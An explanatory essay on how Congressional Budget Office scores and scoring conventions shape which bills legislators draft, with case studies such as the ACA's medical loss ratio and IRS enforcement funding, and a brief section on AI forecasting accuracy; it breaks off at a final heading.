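# How Official Forecasts Change the Options Decision-Makers Consider, and What This Means for AI Advisors

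## What official forecasts are and three ways they affect a choice

An official forecast is a public body's estimate of what will happen under present policy, or under some change to it. Finance ministries forecast tax receipts, and central banks forecast inflation. In the United States, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), an agency that works for Congress, forecasts how a proposed law would affect the federal budget. A forecast can affect a choice in three ways: it can change the outcome, which option the decision-maker picks, or which options anyone drafts in the first place.

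A forecast can change the outcome, as when a navigation app forecasts an empty side road and drivers turn onto it until it fills up. It can change which option people pick, as when a family choosing between the beach and a museum hears a forecast of rain and goes to the museum. The weather is the same either way. It can also change which options people consider. Suppose a couple planning to extend their house know that the bank's valuer counts bedrooms and ignores insulation. They ask their architect for three plans with an extra bedroom, and nobody draws a well-insulated one. This happens before the valuer has seen any plan, and the valuations of all three may be accurate.

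The couple's option set changed, meaning the proposals that people draft and put before a decision-maker, out of all those they could have drafted. How a forecast affects a choice determines whether comparing it with the result is a fair way to check the forecaster's work. If the forecast only guides the pick, the comparison is fair, at least for the option that the decision-maker took. If the forecast changes the outcome, which machine-learning researchers call performative prediction, the comparison can mislead, because the forecast may come true through its own effect or fail because people heeded it. If the forecast changes the option set, the comparison misses that effect entirely, because even perfectly accurate forecasts about three bedroom plans are no evidence about a plan that nobody drew.

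### How the Congressional Budget Office produces a score

Congress created CBO in the Congressional Budget Act of 1974 to strengthen its own role in budgeting and to have an alternative to the executive branch's figures, especially those from the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The act also created the House and Senate Budget Committees, which CBO mainly serves. The leaders of the two chambers jointly appoint CBO's director for a four-year term, and under the act they must choose without regard to party.

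CBO's best-known product is the cost estimate, or score, an official estimate of how a proposal would affect the federal budget. The law requires one for nearly every bill that a full House or Senate committee approves. For changes to income, payroll, estate and excise taxes, CBO must use figures from the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation, a separate congressional body. Offices that produce scores are called scorekeepers, although CBO's documents also use that term for the Budget Committees.

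A score is the difference between two projections of the budget, one with the proposal in force and one without it. The projection without the proposal is called the baseline. It generally assumes that current law will stay the same, and it covers ten years, the usual budget window, which is the period a score covers. An earlier edition of CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* explicitly describes the baseline as a benchmark, not a prediction. Congress often changes laws, so a projection based on current law may be a poor guide to actual deficits.

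The law also requires CBO to depart from current law in several places. CBO must assume that most expiring programs costing more than $50 million a year will continue, that benefits such as Social Security will be paid in full even after a trust fund is exhausted, and that expiring excise taxes will continue to fund their trust funds. CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) estimates the effects of these assumptions on the January 2025 baseline. Over 2026–2035, continuing programs added $1.8 trillion to projected spending, full payment of benefits and highway obligations added $1.7 trillion, and the excise taxes added $0.4 trillion to projected revenue. Together, these assumptions increased the projected deficit by $3.1 trillion before interest.

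The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program accounts for $1.1 trillion of that. A bill that renewed the program unchanged would therefore cost nothing against the baseline, but about $1.1 trillion against a projection in which the program lapsed on schedule, even though the same households would receive the same benefits in both cases. CBO typically reports both kinds of figure when a bill raises the issue.

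CBO's analysts estimate the other half of the difference by taking a bill as written. They ignore what its sponsors intended and do not guess how Congress might later amend it. They do count reactions to the law, such as changes in what farmers plant under a farm bill or in how many people claim a benefit. A conventional estimate holds the overall size of the economy fixed, but Congress can direct CBO to add the feedback from a larger or smaller economy, which CBO calls dynamic analysis.

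According to *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026), CBO typically aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes. A score is therefore not meant to be cautious. If CBO succeeds, actual costs should be above the score about as often as below it.

The window and the baseline rules are scoring conventions, which are standing rules about what a score counts, over what period and against what comparison. Sixteen written scorekeeping guidelines add more. Hadley (2024), in *The Intersection of Legislative Drafting and Federal Budgeting*, says they are meant to attribute each budgetary effect to the legislation that causes it and to treat like cases alike across programs and years. Some guidelines cover transfers of money between programs. Others cover the purchase, lease and sale of government property, or determine which committee's bill is charged when one committee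 creates a program and another funds it. The scorekeepers can revise the guidelines only by unanimous agreement.

Because CBO scores bills under consistent guidelines, a score can differ from the agency's own best forecast. The guidelines exclude some fiscal effects that CBO would add to its baseline as soon as the bill became law. CBO may describe these effects in the text of an estimate, so it can report that it expects a bill to save money and still leave the saving out of the official total.

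CBO makes no policy recommendations because it holds that policy choices involve value judgments the agency should not make. This limits its direct influence on which option is chosen, but does much less to limit its influence on which options are considered. If a convention in its estimates makes one design look cheaper than another with the same real effects, people who draft bills have a reason to prefer that design, even if nobody at CBO recommended it.

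### The volume of work, and how much of it comes before a bill exists

Hadley, then CBO's chief operating officer and general counsel, said the agency usually produces 600 to 800 cost estimates a year. CBO's 2026 introduction puts the figure at about a thousand. Most of the gap comes from roughly 400 estimates a year for bills that the House takes up under suspension of the rules, a fast-track procedure. The earlier edition lists those estimates separately. In a quarterly review published in January 2026, CBO (2026) reported 779 estimates for 2025.

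Informal work is far more common. CBO answers thousands of requests a year for "technical assistance" while committees are still writing bills or debating amendments. The most common request is for a preliminary estimate of how a bill, or even a tentative idea, would affect mandatory spending, which is set by standing law rather than annual appropriations. CBO's director, Swagel (2024), told the House Budget Committee in *How CBO Supports the Congress* that the agency spends more and more of its time at this stage as legislation grows more complex, and that it often supplies many preliminary estimates for a single bill.

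A forecast can change the option set at this stage. Committee staff often receive preliminary figures on a broad range of approaches before they settle on one. CBO states that members of Congress sometimes modify a proposal in response to those figures before the public sees it. The agency keeps the figures and the identity of the committee that requested them confidential until the proposal becomes public. The preliminary figures do not go through the full review that a formal estimate requires.

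There are good reasons for the secrecy, since few legislators would explore an awkward idea if its estimated cost appeared in the newspapers the next day. But it makes the size of the effect very hard to measure. Outsiders generally cannot read the versions of a bill that legislators dropped after a discouraging phone call from an analyst, or learn how many there were.

Formal estimates have fallen behind demand. CBO had 270 in preparation at the end of 2025, and its next quarterly report, CBO (2026), listed 282 at the end of March. Bureaucracy Times' *CBO's Backlog of Congressional Cost Estimates Surges 40% in Six Months* (2026) covers the following two quarters, based on CBO's later reports.

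| Quarter ending | Estimates published in the quarter | Estimates in preparation at its end |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | 166 | 270 |
| March 31, 2026 | 263 | 282 |
| June 30, 2026 | 248 | 353 |
| September 30, 2026 | 314 | 395 |

The queue grew by 46 percent in nine months, even though CBO published nearly twice as many estimates in the last quarter of that period as in the first. The figures don't show whether Congress approved more bills, bills that were harder to estimate, or both. Waiting times vary a good deal. Bureaucracy Times found one bill that got its estimate 13 days after committee approval and another that waited about four months.

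Individual members can also ask for feedback on a draft, but CBO gives committees priority and helps members as time allows. A member who cannot get an estimate in time has to guess it from past scores and known conventions. That guess can shape the draft just as an estimate would.

### Why a score can stop a bill

CBO's estimates are advisory, but they have force because Congress has written budget rules that depend on them. The Budget Committees decide whether to use the estimates in enforcing those rules. Members usually enforce a rule by raising a point of order, which is a floor objection to a bill that breaks it. The House can waive most of these objections by majority vote, while the Senate generally needs 60 of its 100 votes to waive a budget rule.

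The Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985 tied budget-making to forecasts more tightly than any earlier law. It set a maximum deficit for each year, falling to zero by 1991. If the projected deficit for the coming year exceeded the target by more than a small margin, the law required sequestration, or automatic cuts across many programs. Because the test used the projected deficit rather than the actual one, a favorable forecast was enough to avoid the cuts. Congress gave up the fixed targets in 1990, but the act, as amended, still supplies the rules for CBO's baseline.

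Pay-as-you-go rules replaced the targets. They apply to new laws rather than the deficit as a whole, so a law that raises mandatory spending or cuts taxes needs savings elsewhere to cover it. Under the current statute, passed in 2010, OMB keeps running totals of these laws' effects on the deficit over five and ten years. It must order a sequestration if either total shows a net increase in the deficit when a session of Congress ends. OMB generally uses its own estimates. Congress can require it to use those of CBO and the Joint Committee on Taxation, but CBO notes that this has rarely happened. Lawmakers can also avoid the cuts by moving or erasing the balances. The Senate's separate pay-as-you-go rule applies earlier, since it allows a point of order against a bill before the vote on passage.

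Reconciliation is a special procedure, also from the 1974 act, for bills that change spending, taxes or the debt limit. Sponsors use it because such a bill can pass the Senate by simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate, as Criminal Law Library Blog's *Articles Tagged with Congressional Cost Estimates* (2026) explains. In exchange, the bill has to meet budgetary tests, and scores are the evidence of whether it does. A budget resolution, which is Congress's own plan for spending and revenue, instructs committees to change the budget by stated amounts. The Byrd rule lets any senator challenge a provision that would raise deficits after the years the bill covers. If the challenge is valid, keeping the provision takes 60 votes.

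### AI advisors and their accuracy

An AI advisor is an AI system that forecasts the results of possible choices for someone who will act on the forecasts. Whether a language model is an advisor therefore depends on how it is used. A model that estimates the chance of a recession for a curious reader is only a forecaster, but it becomes an advisor when a finance minister asks it how each of three tax plans would affect employment. It is then much like a CBO analyst on the phone with committee staff, and it can influence the minister's choice in all three ways.

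On ordinary questions about future events, AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best humans. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests between bots and professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The strongest individuals still have an edge, as four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot.

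The Forecasting Research Institute reported a similar result in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with a record of exceptional accuracy, and ForecastBench is the institute's ongoing test of AI systems against them. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment objects that the humans answered their questions in mid-2024 and the AI systems now answer different ones, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but the point is fair. The objection does not apply to the Metaculus result, which comes from a head-to-head contest.

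Results on past economic data deserve less trust. A model asked to "forecast" interest rates for 2006 may have been trained on text about 2006. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) checked whether telling models to ignore later information solves this problem. They gave models the same economic statistics and the same cutoff for usable knowledge, and changed only the date on which the forecast was supposedly made. A model that followed the instruction should have produced the same spread of forecasts whichever date it was given, but none of the models they tested did.

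Advice also requires conditional forecasts, which these contests mostly do not test. A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if someone takes a particular option. A budget score combines two of them, one with the bill and one without. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and puts conditional forecasting first among the remaining challenges. Conditional forecasts are hard to evaluate, whether a human or an AI makes them. Congress either passes the bill or does not, so only one of the two forecasts can be compared with what happens.

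## How scoring conventions changed the content of American bills

People who draft federal legislation report that they change it to suit the score. The broadest evidence comes from *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2013), a survey designed to find out whether Congress writes laws the way judges assume it does. Law professors Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman interviewed 137 congressional staff, most of them lawyers with drafting duties, over five months in 2011 and 2012. They asked everyone the same 171 questions, many of them about judges' rules of thumb, such as the presumption that a word keeps one meaning throughout a statute.

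Of the 137 staff, 54 worked for Democrats, 52 for Republicans and 31 in nonpartisan posts. They came from 26 committees and from the two offices that turn policy outlines into legal text. Staff could comment on any answer, and at the end the interviewers asked what they had left out. The interviewers collected more than 4,000 comments.

Many of those comments concerned pressures that courts rarely consider, including the budget score. In their second article on the survey, published in 2014, Bressman and Gluck report that staff said the score had an enormous impact on the wording of laws. Sarin (2026), in *Broken Budgeting*, quotes two more passages from that article. In one, a drafter tells Bressman and Gluck that in tax and spending programs "you live and die by the score." In the other, they write that drafters "routinely change bill text to bring legislation within a budgetary goal."

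Staff had little reason to exaggerate the point in a survey about judges, so it is hard to doubt that scores change wording. The survey is weaker evidence of how often they do. The 137 respondents were about a fifth of the roughly 650 counsels on committees and in the drafting offices, and they chose to take part, so people with strong views about drafting may be overrepresented. "Routinely" also summarizes what staff remembered, not a count of bills.

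CBO takes part in these adjustments openly. In *The Congressional Bureaucracy*, a 2020 study of Congress's nonpartisan offices, Cross and Gluck report that CBO often helps staff design bills that stay within a chosen level of spending.

A member who trims a bill after learning that it would cost twice as much as expected is using the forecast as Congress intended. Such changes become gaming when they improve the score without a matching improvement in the bill's real effects.

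Philip Joyce, a professor of public policy, worked at CBO in the early 1990s and later wrote a book about the agency. *The Role of the Congressional Budget Office in a Modern Congress* (Joyce, 2021), his testimony to a House committee, describes two ways scores affect bills. Sponsors change some bills after seeing a formal or informal estimate, and they write others with scoring in mind from the start. Bills of the second kind are harder to study because there may be no earlier version to compare with the final one.

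Joyce's main example was the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that expanded health insurance. President Obama had said he would not sign a bill that added to the deficit, so the sponsors needed a good score for the bill to become law. According to Joyce, many of the act's provisions were included, at least in their final form, because the drafters knew how CBO would score them. In December 2008, before the debate began, CBO had published a guide to how it would analyze health proposals and a separate volume of options with their costs. Joyce said this took some of the guesswork out of developing proposals.

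The *New York Times* reported in March 2010 that whenever CBO judged that part of the bill threatened the cost targets, Democrats "just adjusted the underlying legislation" until it met them (quoted in Gluck 2012, *The “CBO Canon” and the Debate Over Tax Credits*). Gluck argues that the link between scoring and drafting is so close that courts should presume an ambiguous law means what CBO assumed when scoring it. She applied this to a dispute over whether the act's insurance subsidies covered people in states where the federal government ran the insurance marketplace. CBO had assumed throughout the debate that they did.

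*Phil Rocco on the Democrats’ trick handcuffs* quotes Senator Chuck Grassley, who once said, "CBO is God around here." Joyce, however, thinks CBO has had less influence on the government's overall finances during the past two decades, when Congress has cared less about deficits, but that its estimates for individual bills have remained influential.

### The 90 percent rule for health insurers

The Affordable Care Act also provides the clearest documented case of a scoring convention changing a single provision. CBO had to decide whether to count premiums paid to private insurers in the federal budget, which depended on how tightly the law controlled the insurers.

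CBO had faced a similar question in 1994. President Clinton's health plan would have required employers and individuals to pay premiums into regional purchasing bodies called alliances. CBO concluded that these payments were compulsory under federal law and should appear in the budget as federal receipts, even though they would have gone to the alliances rather than the Treasury. That made the plan look like a very large expansion of government. Congress never passed the plan, and Cross and Gluck count unfavorable CBO forecasts among the causes. But the source they cite emphasizes CBO's refusal to credit the plan with large savings from competition among insurers, so the plan's failure can't be attributed to the ruling on premiums alone.

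Sponsors of the next major reform therefore had reason to keep premiums out of the budget, and CBO gave them guidance on how to do it. Its 2008 guide covered the budgetary treatment of legally required insurance payments. In May 2009 it published a brief setting out a general test. CBO would ask whether a proposal made insurance "an essentially governmental program," with tight federal control and little choice for buyers and sellers, or left real flexibility in the types, prices and number of private insurers.

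The bill Senate Majority Leader Harry Reid proposed that fall passed the test. It required people to buy insurance, subsidized many of them and set standards for benefits, but CBO judged that buyers and insurers would still have enough choice. Premiums would therefore stay outside the budget, except in transactions that directly involved the government.

A later proposal set a stricter rule for insurers' medical loss ratio, the share of premiums that an insurer spends on health care. The rest covers administration, marketing and profit. An insurer that spent less than 90 percent of premiums on care would have to refund the difference to its customers. Congress asked CBO whether adding this rule would change its view of the bill.

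CBO replied on December 13, 2009, in a short memo, *Budgetary Treatment of Proposals to Regulate Medical Loss Ratios*. It reasoned that an insurer below the minimum could raise the share of premiums going to claims by accepting lower profits or spending less on managing patients' care. The insurer could instead pay the refunds, but it could not recover them by raising premiums, because it would have to refund the increase too. Or it could leave the market. Each response would reduce the variety of insurance on sale, which was the flexibility that CBO's test measured.

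The size of that loss of flexibility depended on how many insurers the rule would affect. CBO held that if a minimum affected most of them, the loss, combined with the bill's other provisions, would make insurance in those markets part of the federal budget, and all payments related to health insurance policies would count as federal cash flows. It found that a 90 percent minimum would have this effect.

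CBO also said that premiums would stay outside the budget if the minimum loss ratio was no higher than 80 percent for individual and small-group insurance and 85 percent for large groups. It based these limits on its estimate of the levels above which a significant minority of insurers would be affected, taking into account how the bill itself would change the markets. It acknowledged that loss ratios fall along a continuum and that any precise cutoff was difficult to set.

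On December 19, six days after the memo, Reid introduced an amendment that set the minimum at 80 percent for individual and small-group insurance and 85 percent for large groups. The Senate passed the bill on December 24, and those minimums became law in 2010.

A 90 percent rule would let an insurer keep $100 of every $1,000 in premiums for administration and profit. The enacted rule lets it keep $150 in the large-group market and $200 in the individual and small-group markets.

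The documents establish the order of events and the match between CBO's limits and the law. That match is hard to explain as coincidence. Reid's amendment used two different minimums, divided the market as CBO had, and set each minimum at the highest level CBO had cleared. A sponsor who wanted the strictest rule possible without bringing premiums into the budget would do exactly this. A sponsor responding only to pressure from insurers could have set the minimums anywhere below those limits.

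No drafter explains the choice in the documents, so the motive isn't established. The documents also don't show whether the Senate would have passed a 90 percent rule if CBO had classified it differently. Reid needed all 60 members of his caucus to end debate, and some may have preferred a lower minimum for other reasons. It is also unclear who first suggested 80 and 85 percent. Staff may have raised those figures with CBO privately before CBO put them in writing.

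Whether this was gaming is debatable. Lowering the minimum gave insurers more freedom, which is what CBO's test was about, so the real effects changed along with the classification. But moving the minimum by a few percentage points changed insurers' freedom only slightly, while it moved every premium in a market into or out of the budget. This may have had little effect on the deficit, since premiums counted as revenue would have largely offset claims counted as spending. It did change the recorded size of the government, which sponsors who remembered 1994 had good reason to care about.

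### Money for enforcement counts only as a cost

In the insurance case, CBO made a judgment about one bill. Other conventions apply to every bill of a certain kind, and one of them discourages spending that would reduce the deficit.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) collects more federal tax when it has more auditors, and agencies that look for fraud in benefit programs save more money when they have more staff. Levy's 2018 article *Spending Money To Make Money*, based partly on interviews with 13 current and former budget staffers, calls the spending the primary effect of extra funding and the resulting revenue or savings the secondary effect. Under scorekeeping guidelines 3 and 14, scorekeepers count only the primary effect.

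The guidelines do this by tying scores to changes in the law. Under Guideline 3, scorekeepers hold tax revenue and benefit spending at the levels expected under current law unless Congress changes the laws that govern them. Hiring auditors does not change anyone's tax rate, so the score shows no new revenue. Under Guideline 14, money for administering a program cannot be scored as increasing receipts or reducing direct spending. Levy stresses that the guidelines came largely from the Budget Committees and that CBO takes no position on them. CBO knows that money for auditors would bring in more than it costs.

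Levy's example from the Social Security Administration shows how far the score can be from the expected result. The agency reviews whether people who receive disability benefits still qualify for them, and in 2014 it had a backlog of 900,000 reviews. CBO estimated in 2011 that spending an extra $4 billion on these reviews would save $12 billion. Under the guidelines, the $4 billion counts as a cost, but the $12 billion doesn't count as savings. A member who proposed cutting the $4 billion would get credit for saving it, although the cut would leave the government $8 billion worse off.

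Levy cites savings of $1.50 for each extra dollar spent on a program against health care fraud and about $2 for checks on unemployment insurance. Estimates for some IRS enforcement run as high as $9. Congress nevertheless cut the IRS's budget by 15 percent after inflation between 2010 and 2016.

Levy sees the guidelines as a key source of this underfunding. They probably contribute, but some of his own evidence points to other causes. Since the 1990s, Congress has at times allowed extra room under its spending limits that it can use only for enforcement, which removes much of the penalty. This worked in the 1990s but has worked unevenly since. For three years running in the 2010s, a Senate committee approved the full extra amount for Social Security's reviews, but negotiators dropped all of it in talks with the House. When Congress declines to spend money set aside for enforcement, it has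 reasons beyond the score, such as many members' opposition to a larger IRS.

The guidelines also favor bills that grant new enforcement powers over bills that fund existing ones, even when the funding might work better. CBO can count savings from a new power, because Congress has changed the law, but not from money to use the powers an agency already has. A sponsor who needs savings to pay for something else therefore has a strong reason to grant new powers, even if the agency lacks the staff to use its old ones. Levy argues that agencies end up with broad authority and few resources, and then take the blame for using their authority badly.

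The largest recent test was the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which gave the IRS about $80 billion. CBO expected the money to raise around $200 billion over ten years, or about $120 billion more than it cost. The guidelines kept that revenue out of the official total. Sarin argues that CBO's figure was far too low. She worked on tax collection at the Treasury during the Biden administration, so she has a stake in the question, but she sets out the assumptions behind her own estimate.

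She adds efficiency gains, such as those from better technology, and deterrence to CBO's estimate. Deterrence means that people cheat less when they see more audits, even if the IRS never audits them. She assumes that deterrence brings in as much revenue as direct enforcement in one version and three times as much in the other. The table shows the totals of her yearly figures.

| Estimate of extra revenue from $80 billion for the IRS | First ten years | Through year 20 |
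|---|---|---|
| CBO | $204 billion | no estimate after the first ten years |
| Sarin, deterrence equal to direct revenue | $889 billion | $3.1 trillion |
| Sarin, deterrence three times direct revenue | $1.4 trillion | $5.1 trillion |

Sarin points out that by year 20 her highest total is more than 25 times CBO's. Much of that gap arises because her estimate covers two decades and CBO's covers one, and her table enters zero for CBO after that. Over the ten years that both estimates cover, her totals are about four and seven times CBO's. She acknowledges that her estimate for the second decade also depends on a future Congress paying to keep the new staff and maintain the new technology.

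Much of the remaining dispute is over how quickly returns fall as the IRS grows. CBO assumes that the first extra dollars go to the most profitable audits and later ones yield much less. Sarin doubts that this applies to an agency that has fewer revenue agents than at any time since World War II and audits almost no partnerships. CBO had recently used a peak return of $7.10 per dollar for enforcement, while its estimate for the whole $80 billion implied about $2.50. Other estimates fall between Sarin's and CBO's. The Treasury expected $400 billion, and Sarin's earlier work with Mark Mazur, a former Treasury official, gave a range from $560 billion to nearly $1 trillion.

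Even if CBO is right about the first decade, the ten-year window adds to the problem because it includes all of the slow start and little of the revenue that comes after it. The IRS has to hire and train auditors before they bring in much money, and by one estimate a revenue agent takes up to five years to become fully productive. In CBO's figures, the extra revenue grows from $2.9 billion in the first full year to $37.6 billion in the eighth.

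The conventions may have delayed the $80 billion in IRS funding, but Congress did pass it. Sponsors first included IRS funding in the 2021 infrastructure deal, so that expected revenue from enforcement would help pay for other spending, and then removed it. Sarin names scoring as one obstacle. Political opposition to the IRS was another, and her evidence does not separate their effects.

### Whether the conventions favor one side

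Sarin makes a broader claim than Levy, arguing that scoring works against progressive policy as a whole, even though the people who do it are neutral. A preschool program, for example, costs money from its first year, but the children who attend it will not earn wages or pay taxes within ten years. CBO put the federal cost of the Biden administration's preschool plan at $109 billion over a decade. Any gain from better-educated adults would come after that decade, and much of it would go to the adults themselves, not to the Treasury.

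Her main example is the child tax credit, a payment to families with children that Congress expanded for 2021. Outside researchers found that food insufficiency fell by 26 percent among the households they studied, and another team found that material hardship fell by 17 percent among low-income families. The Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates the effects of tax bills, focused on revenue and on a predicted fall in employment. The second team found no significant short-run fall in employment. Congress let the expansion expire, and the child poverty rate more than doubled in 2022.

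Sarin believes that lawmakers gave the benefits too little weight because the official estimates left them out. That is plausible, but the benefits were public knowledge, since academics and government statisticians were measuring them as the payments went out. Senator Joe Manchin, whose vote decided the matter, wanted a cheaper credit with a work requirement, and it is unclear whether a child poverty figure in the official estimate would have changed his mind. The short-run finding on employment also may not apply to a permanent credit, because parents may react differently to one. Sarin notes that some estimates for a permanent expansion show a modest fall in employment.

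Preventive health care raises the same issue on a smaller scale. Representative Diana DeGette once proposed that Medicare and Medicaid, the government's two main health insurance programs, pay for help to quit smoking. She expected the bill to save money later by preventing cancer and other diseases. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers push changes to CBO scoring for preventive health* (2024), CBO told her the provision would raise the bill's costs. A longer window might not have helped her because, as Joyce points out, people who live longer may also spend more years on government-funded health care. A measure can therefore save lives and still cost the government money, even over a lifetime. In such a case the score can be accurate, but treating it as a verdict on the whole bill is misleading.

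Conservative critics see a bias in the other direction. The Heritage Foundation's *Budget accuracy has a conservative bias* assumes that legislators overrate their own large ideas and so tend to create too much government unless accurate scores restrain them. It objects that CBO scored the Affordable Care Act without counting the law's effects on the wider economy. If the law discouraged work or investment, that omission made it look cheaper than it was.

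Sarin also objects to this convention and wants scorekeepers to count effects on the wider economy, because she expects some public programs and skilled immigration to make it grow. Leaving those effects out helps proposals that would shrink the economy and hurts those that would enlarge it. Each side's complaint therefore depends on what it believes its opponents' policies do, and the convention's existence doesn't show which side is right.

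The ten-year window has a clearer bias, against any proposal with early costs and late benefits, whoever sponsors it. Many progressive programs fit that pattern, as Sarin says, but so would a tax cut whose supporters expected investment to build up over 20 years. The enforcement guidelines are harder still to place on a left-right scale. Levy notes that Congress could use the recovered money for poverty programs, tax cuts or lower deficits. He thinks weak enforcement is regressive, though, because it amounts to a subsidy for people who escape it.

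Sarin also points out that Congress has recently found it easier to cut taxes for the wealthy and large corporations than to expand programs for children. This is weak evidence of bias in scoring, because tax cuts also count as costs in the same ten-year window, and which party controlled Congress explains much of what it passed. The Affordable Care Act is a major counterexample, since it greatly expanded public support for health insurance and passed while its sponsors were working hard to meet CBO's targets.

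Few of these critics accuse CBO's staff of partisanship. The Ethics and Public Policy Center (2017), a conservative research institute, wrote during the fight over a Republican health bill that CBO "is not politically biased" and that its problems were structural. Sarin, on the left, largely agrees. Joyce told Congress that he saw little evidence that CBO systematically underestimates costs. He added that CBO does not routinely check its cost estimates against results. He said this is partly because Congress never enacts most of the bills CBO scores, and partly because nobody can easily separate the cost of a change to an existing program from what the program would have cost anyway.

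### Bills that nobody drafts

The cases so far are known because CBO published its memo on health insurers and the enforcement guidelines are in print. There is no such public record of an idea that staff dropped after a confidential preliminary estimate. If staff never raised the idea because they already knew the convention, even CBO may have no record of it.

For this reason, collecting more cases would not show how common the effect is. Suppose committee staff consider 100 ideas in a year. They drop 30 after discouraging preliminary estimates, rewrite 20 to improve the score and leave 50 alone, so the public sees 70 bills. If documents reveal the reason for a change in two of those bills, an outsider would count an effect in about 3 percent of bills, although scores had influenced half of the ideas.

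These counts may also overstate the influence of scores. Some of the 30 abandoned ideas might have failed anyway because they had few supporters, and a discouraging estimate gave their sponsors an excuse to drop them. Sponsors might have made some of the 20 rewrites anyway because they were good changes. The best-known examples also come from a few very large bills with tight budget targets and intense press coverage, and drafters of ordinary bills may give scores less attention. Joyce says lower-profile examples occur every year, but he does not count them in his testimony.

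Interviews partly solve this problem, because drafters remember proposals that never became public. The survey of 137 staff is therefore more informative about abandoned ideas than any collection of enacted laws. But drafters can only recall ideas that somebody raised. If working with the same convention for 30 years has narrowed what people think of, interviews would not reveal it.

CBO's prominence is easier to measure statistically than its effect on drafting. In a study that Sarin cites, Philip Rocco compared the annual federal deficit with the number of *New York Times* articles that mentioned CBO that year. In all three of his models, larger deficits were associated with more coverage. This is consistent with the idea that concern about deficits gives scorekeepers more influence, but a newspaper can mention CBO often without any bill changing. To measure the effect on bills, researchers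 would need drafts from before and after a preliminary estimate, along with similar drafts whose sponsors never received one.

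## Savings that exist mainly in the score

CBO's own figures show how several of the main methods of gaming a score work. The simplest is to delay the start of a program within the ten-year budget window. A program that costs $100 billion a year scores at $1 trillion if it starts right away but $800 billion if it starts in year three, even though its annual cost once running is the same.

The $200 billion difference is real, because the government spends nothing on the program in the first two years. The late start misleads when sponsors pair it with a tax that begins at once. If the tax raises $80 billion a year, it brings in $800 billion over the window, and the bill appears to pay for itself. But from year three, the program costs $20 billion a year more than the tax raises. The $160 billion collected in the first two years covers that gap until the window closes, after which the bill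 adds $20 billion a year to the deficit.

The Affordable Care Act had a late start of this kind, since most of its insurance subsidies began in 2014, the fifth year of the window. Elmendorf (2010), then CBO's director, estimated in the presentation *The Effects Of Health Reform on the Federal Budget* that expanding coverage would cost $788 billion over ten years, with $172 billion of that in 2019. Ten years at the 2019 rate would cost more than twice the ten-year score, though part of that gap comes from rising medical costs.

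Elmendorf gave both figures, and in CBO's projections the late start did not hide a net cost, because CBO expected the law's savings and taxes to grow too and projected lower deficits in the second decade. He warned that the reduction depended on policies Congress might find hard to keep. If a tax on expensive health plans and a board to limit Medicare spending never took effect, and Congress loosened two other restraints, the law would raise deficits in that decade. The subsidies did begin in 2014, but Congress later repealed both the tax and the board before either started operating.

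### Laws written to expire

An early end date lowers a score just as a late start does. CBO takes a law as written, so it counts no cost after the law expires. In the Senate, an end date also helps with the Byrd rule, because a tax cut that has lapsed cannot raise deficits in later years. Joyce (2024) writes in *The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act at 50* that many tax laws include end dates for this reason. As a result, CBO's projections for later years were sometimes too optimistic, because they assumed tax increases that few people expected Congress to allow.

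Congress passed President George W. Bush's 2001 tax cuts through reconciliation, when official projections showed surpluses of more than $5.6 trillion over ten years. The law stated that the cuts would end after 2010, and CBO's baseline showed taxes rising then. Congress extended the cuts for two years and then, in January 2013, made most of them permanent. Haynes Boone, a law firm, lists tax breaks for adoption and employer-paid education among the provisions that survived.

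Democrats gave many programs in the Build Back Better bill end dates, and the House passed the bill in November 2021. Two Republicans, Senator Lindsey Graham and Representative Jason Smith, asked CBO what the bill would cost if the temporary programs became permanent. CBO's *Budgetary Effects of Making Specified Policies in the Build Back Better Act* (2021) estimated the 2022–2031 cost at $0.2 trillion for the bill as passed and $3.0 trillion for the permanent version. Both estimates include interest and the revenue from tax enforcement that official scores leave out. The table shows CBO's figures for four programs.

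| Program | Ends after | Ten-year cost as passed | Ten-year cost if permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger child tax credit | 2022 | $185 billion | $1,597 billion |
| Child care and preschool | 2027 | $381 billion | $752 billion |
| Health insurance subsidies | 2025 and 2026 | $74 billion | $220 billion |
| Larger earned income tax credit | 2022 | $13 billion | $135 billion |

Before interest, the child tax credit accounts for more than half of the difference between the two versions. CBO noted that under the law at the time, the ordinary credit would fall from $2,000 to $1,000 per child after 2025, so keeping the larger credit would cost more in later years.

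According to CNN (2021), Democratic leaders Chuck Schumer, the Senate Majority Leader, and Nancy Pelosi, the House Speaker, called the second estimate "fake," arguing that Congress would find savings to pay for any extension. CBO replied that Graham and Smith had specified what to estimate. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities argued in *Assessing Build Back Better's Fiscal Impact* that such an estimate was neither the bill's true cost nor a plausible prediction of what Congress would do. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, published similar figures but also noted in *CBO Estimates a Permanent Build Back Better* that President Biden had promised to offset extensions.

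The two estimates mark the ends of a range, from the first, in which Congress renews nothing, to the second, in which it renews everything and pays for none of it. The 2001 tax cuts ended up near the second. Congress let the 2021 expansion of the child tax credit lapse, however, and has never restored it in that form. So an end date can actually limit a program, even when its sponsors hope it will be extended.

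Senator Manchin called the second estimate "very sobering," as ADN America's *Biden's Build Back Better will add $3 trillion to deficits* (2021) reported. He came out against the bill later that month. The estimate may have contributed, but he had been objecting to the bill's size for months. In August 2022 Congress passed the much smaller Inflation Reduction Act under the same bill number.

### Premiums that arrive before benefits

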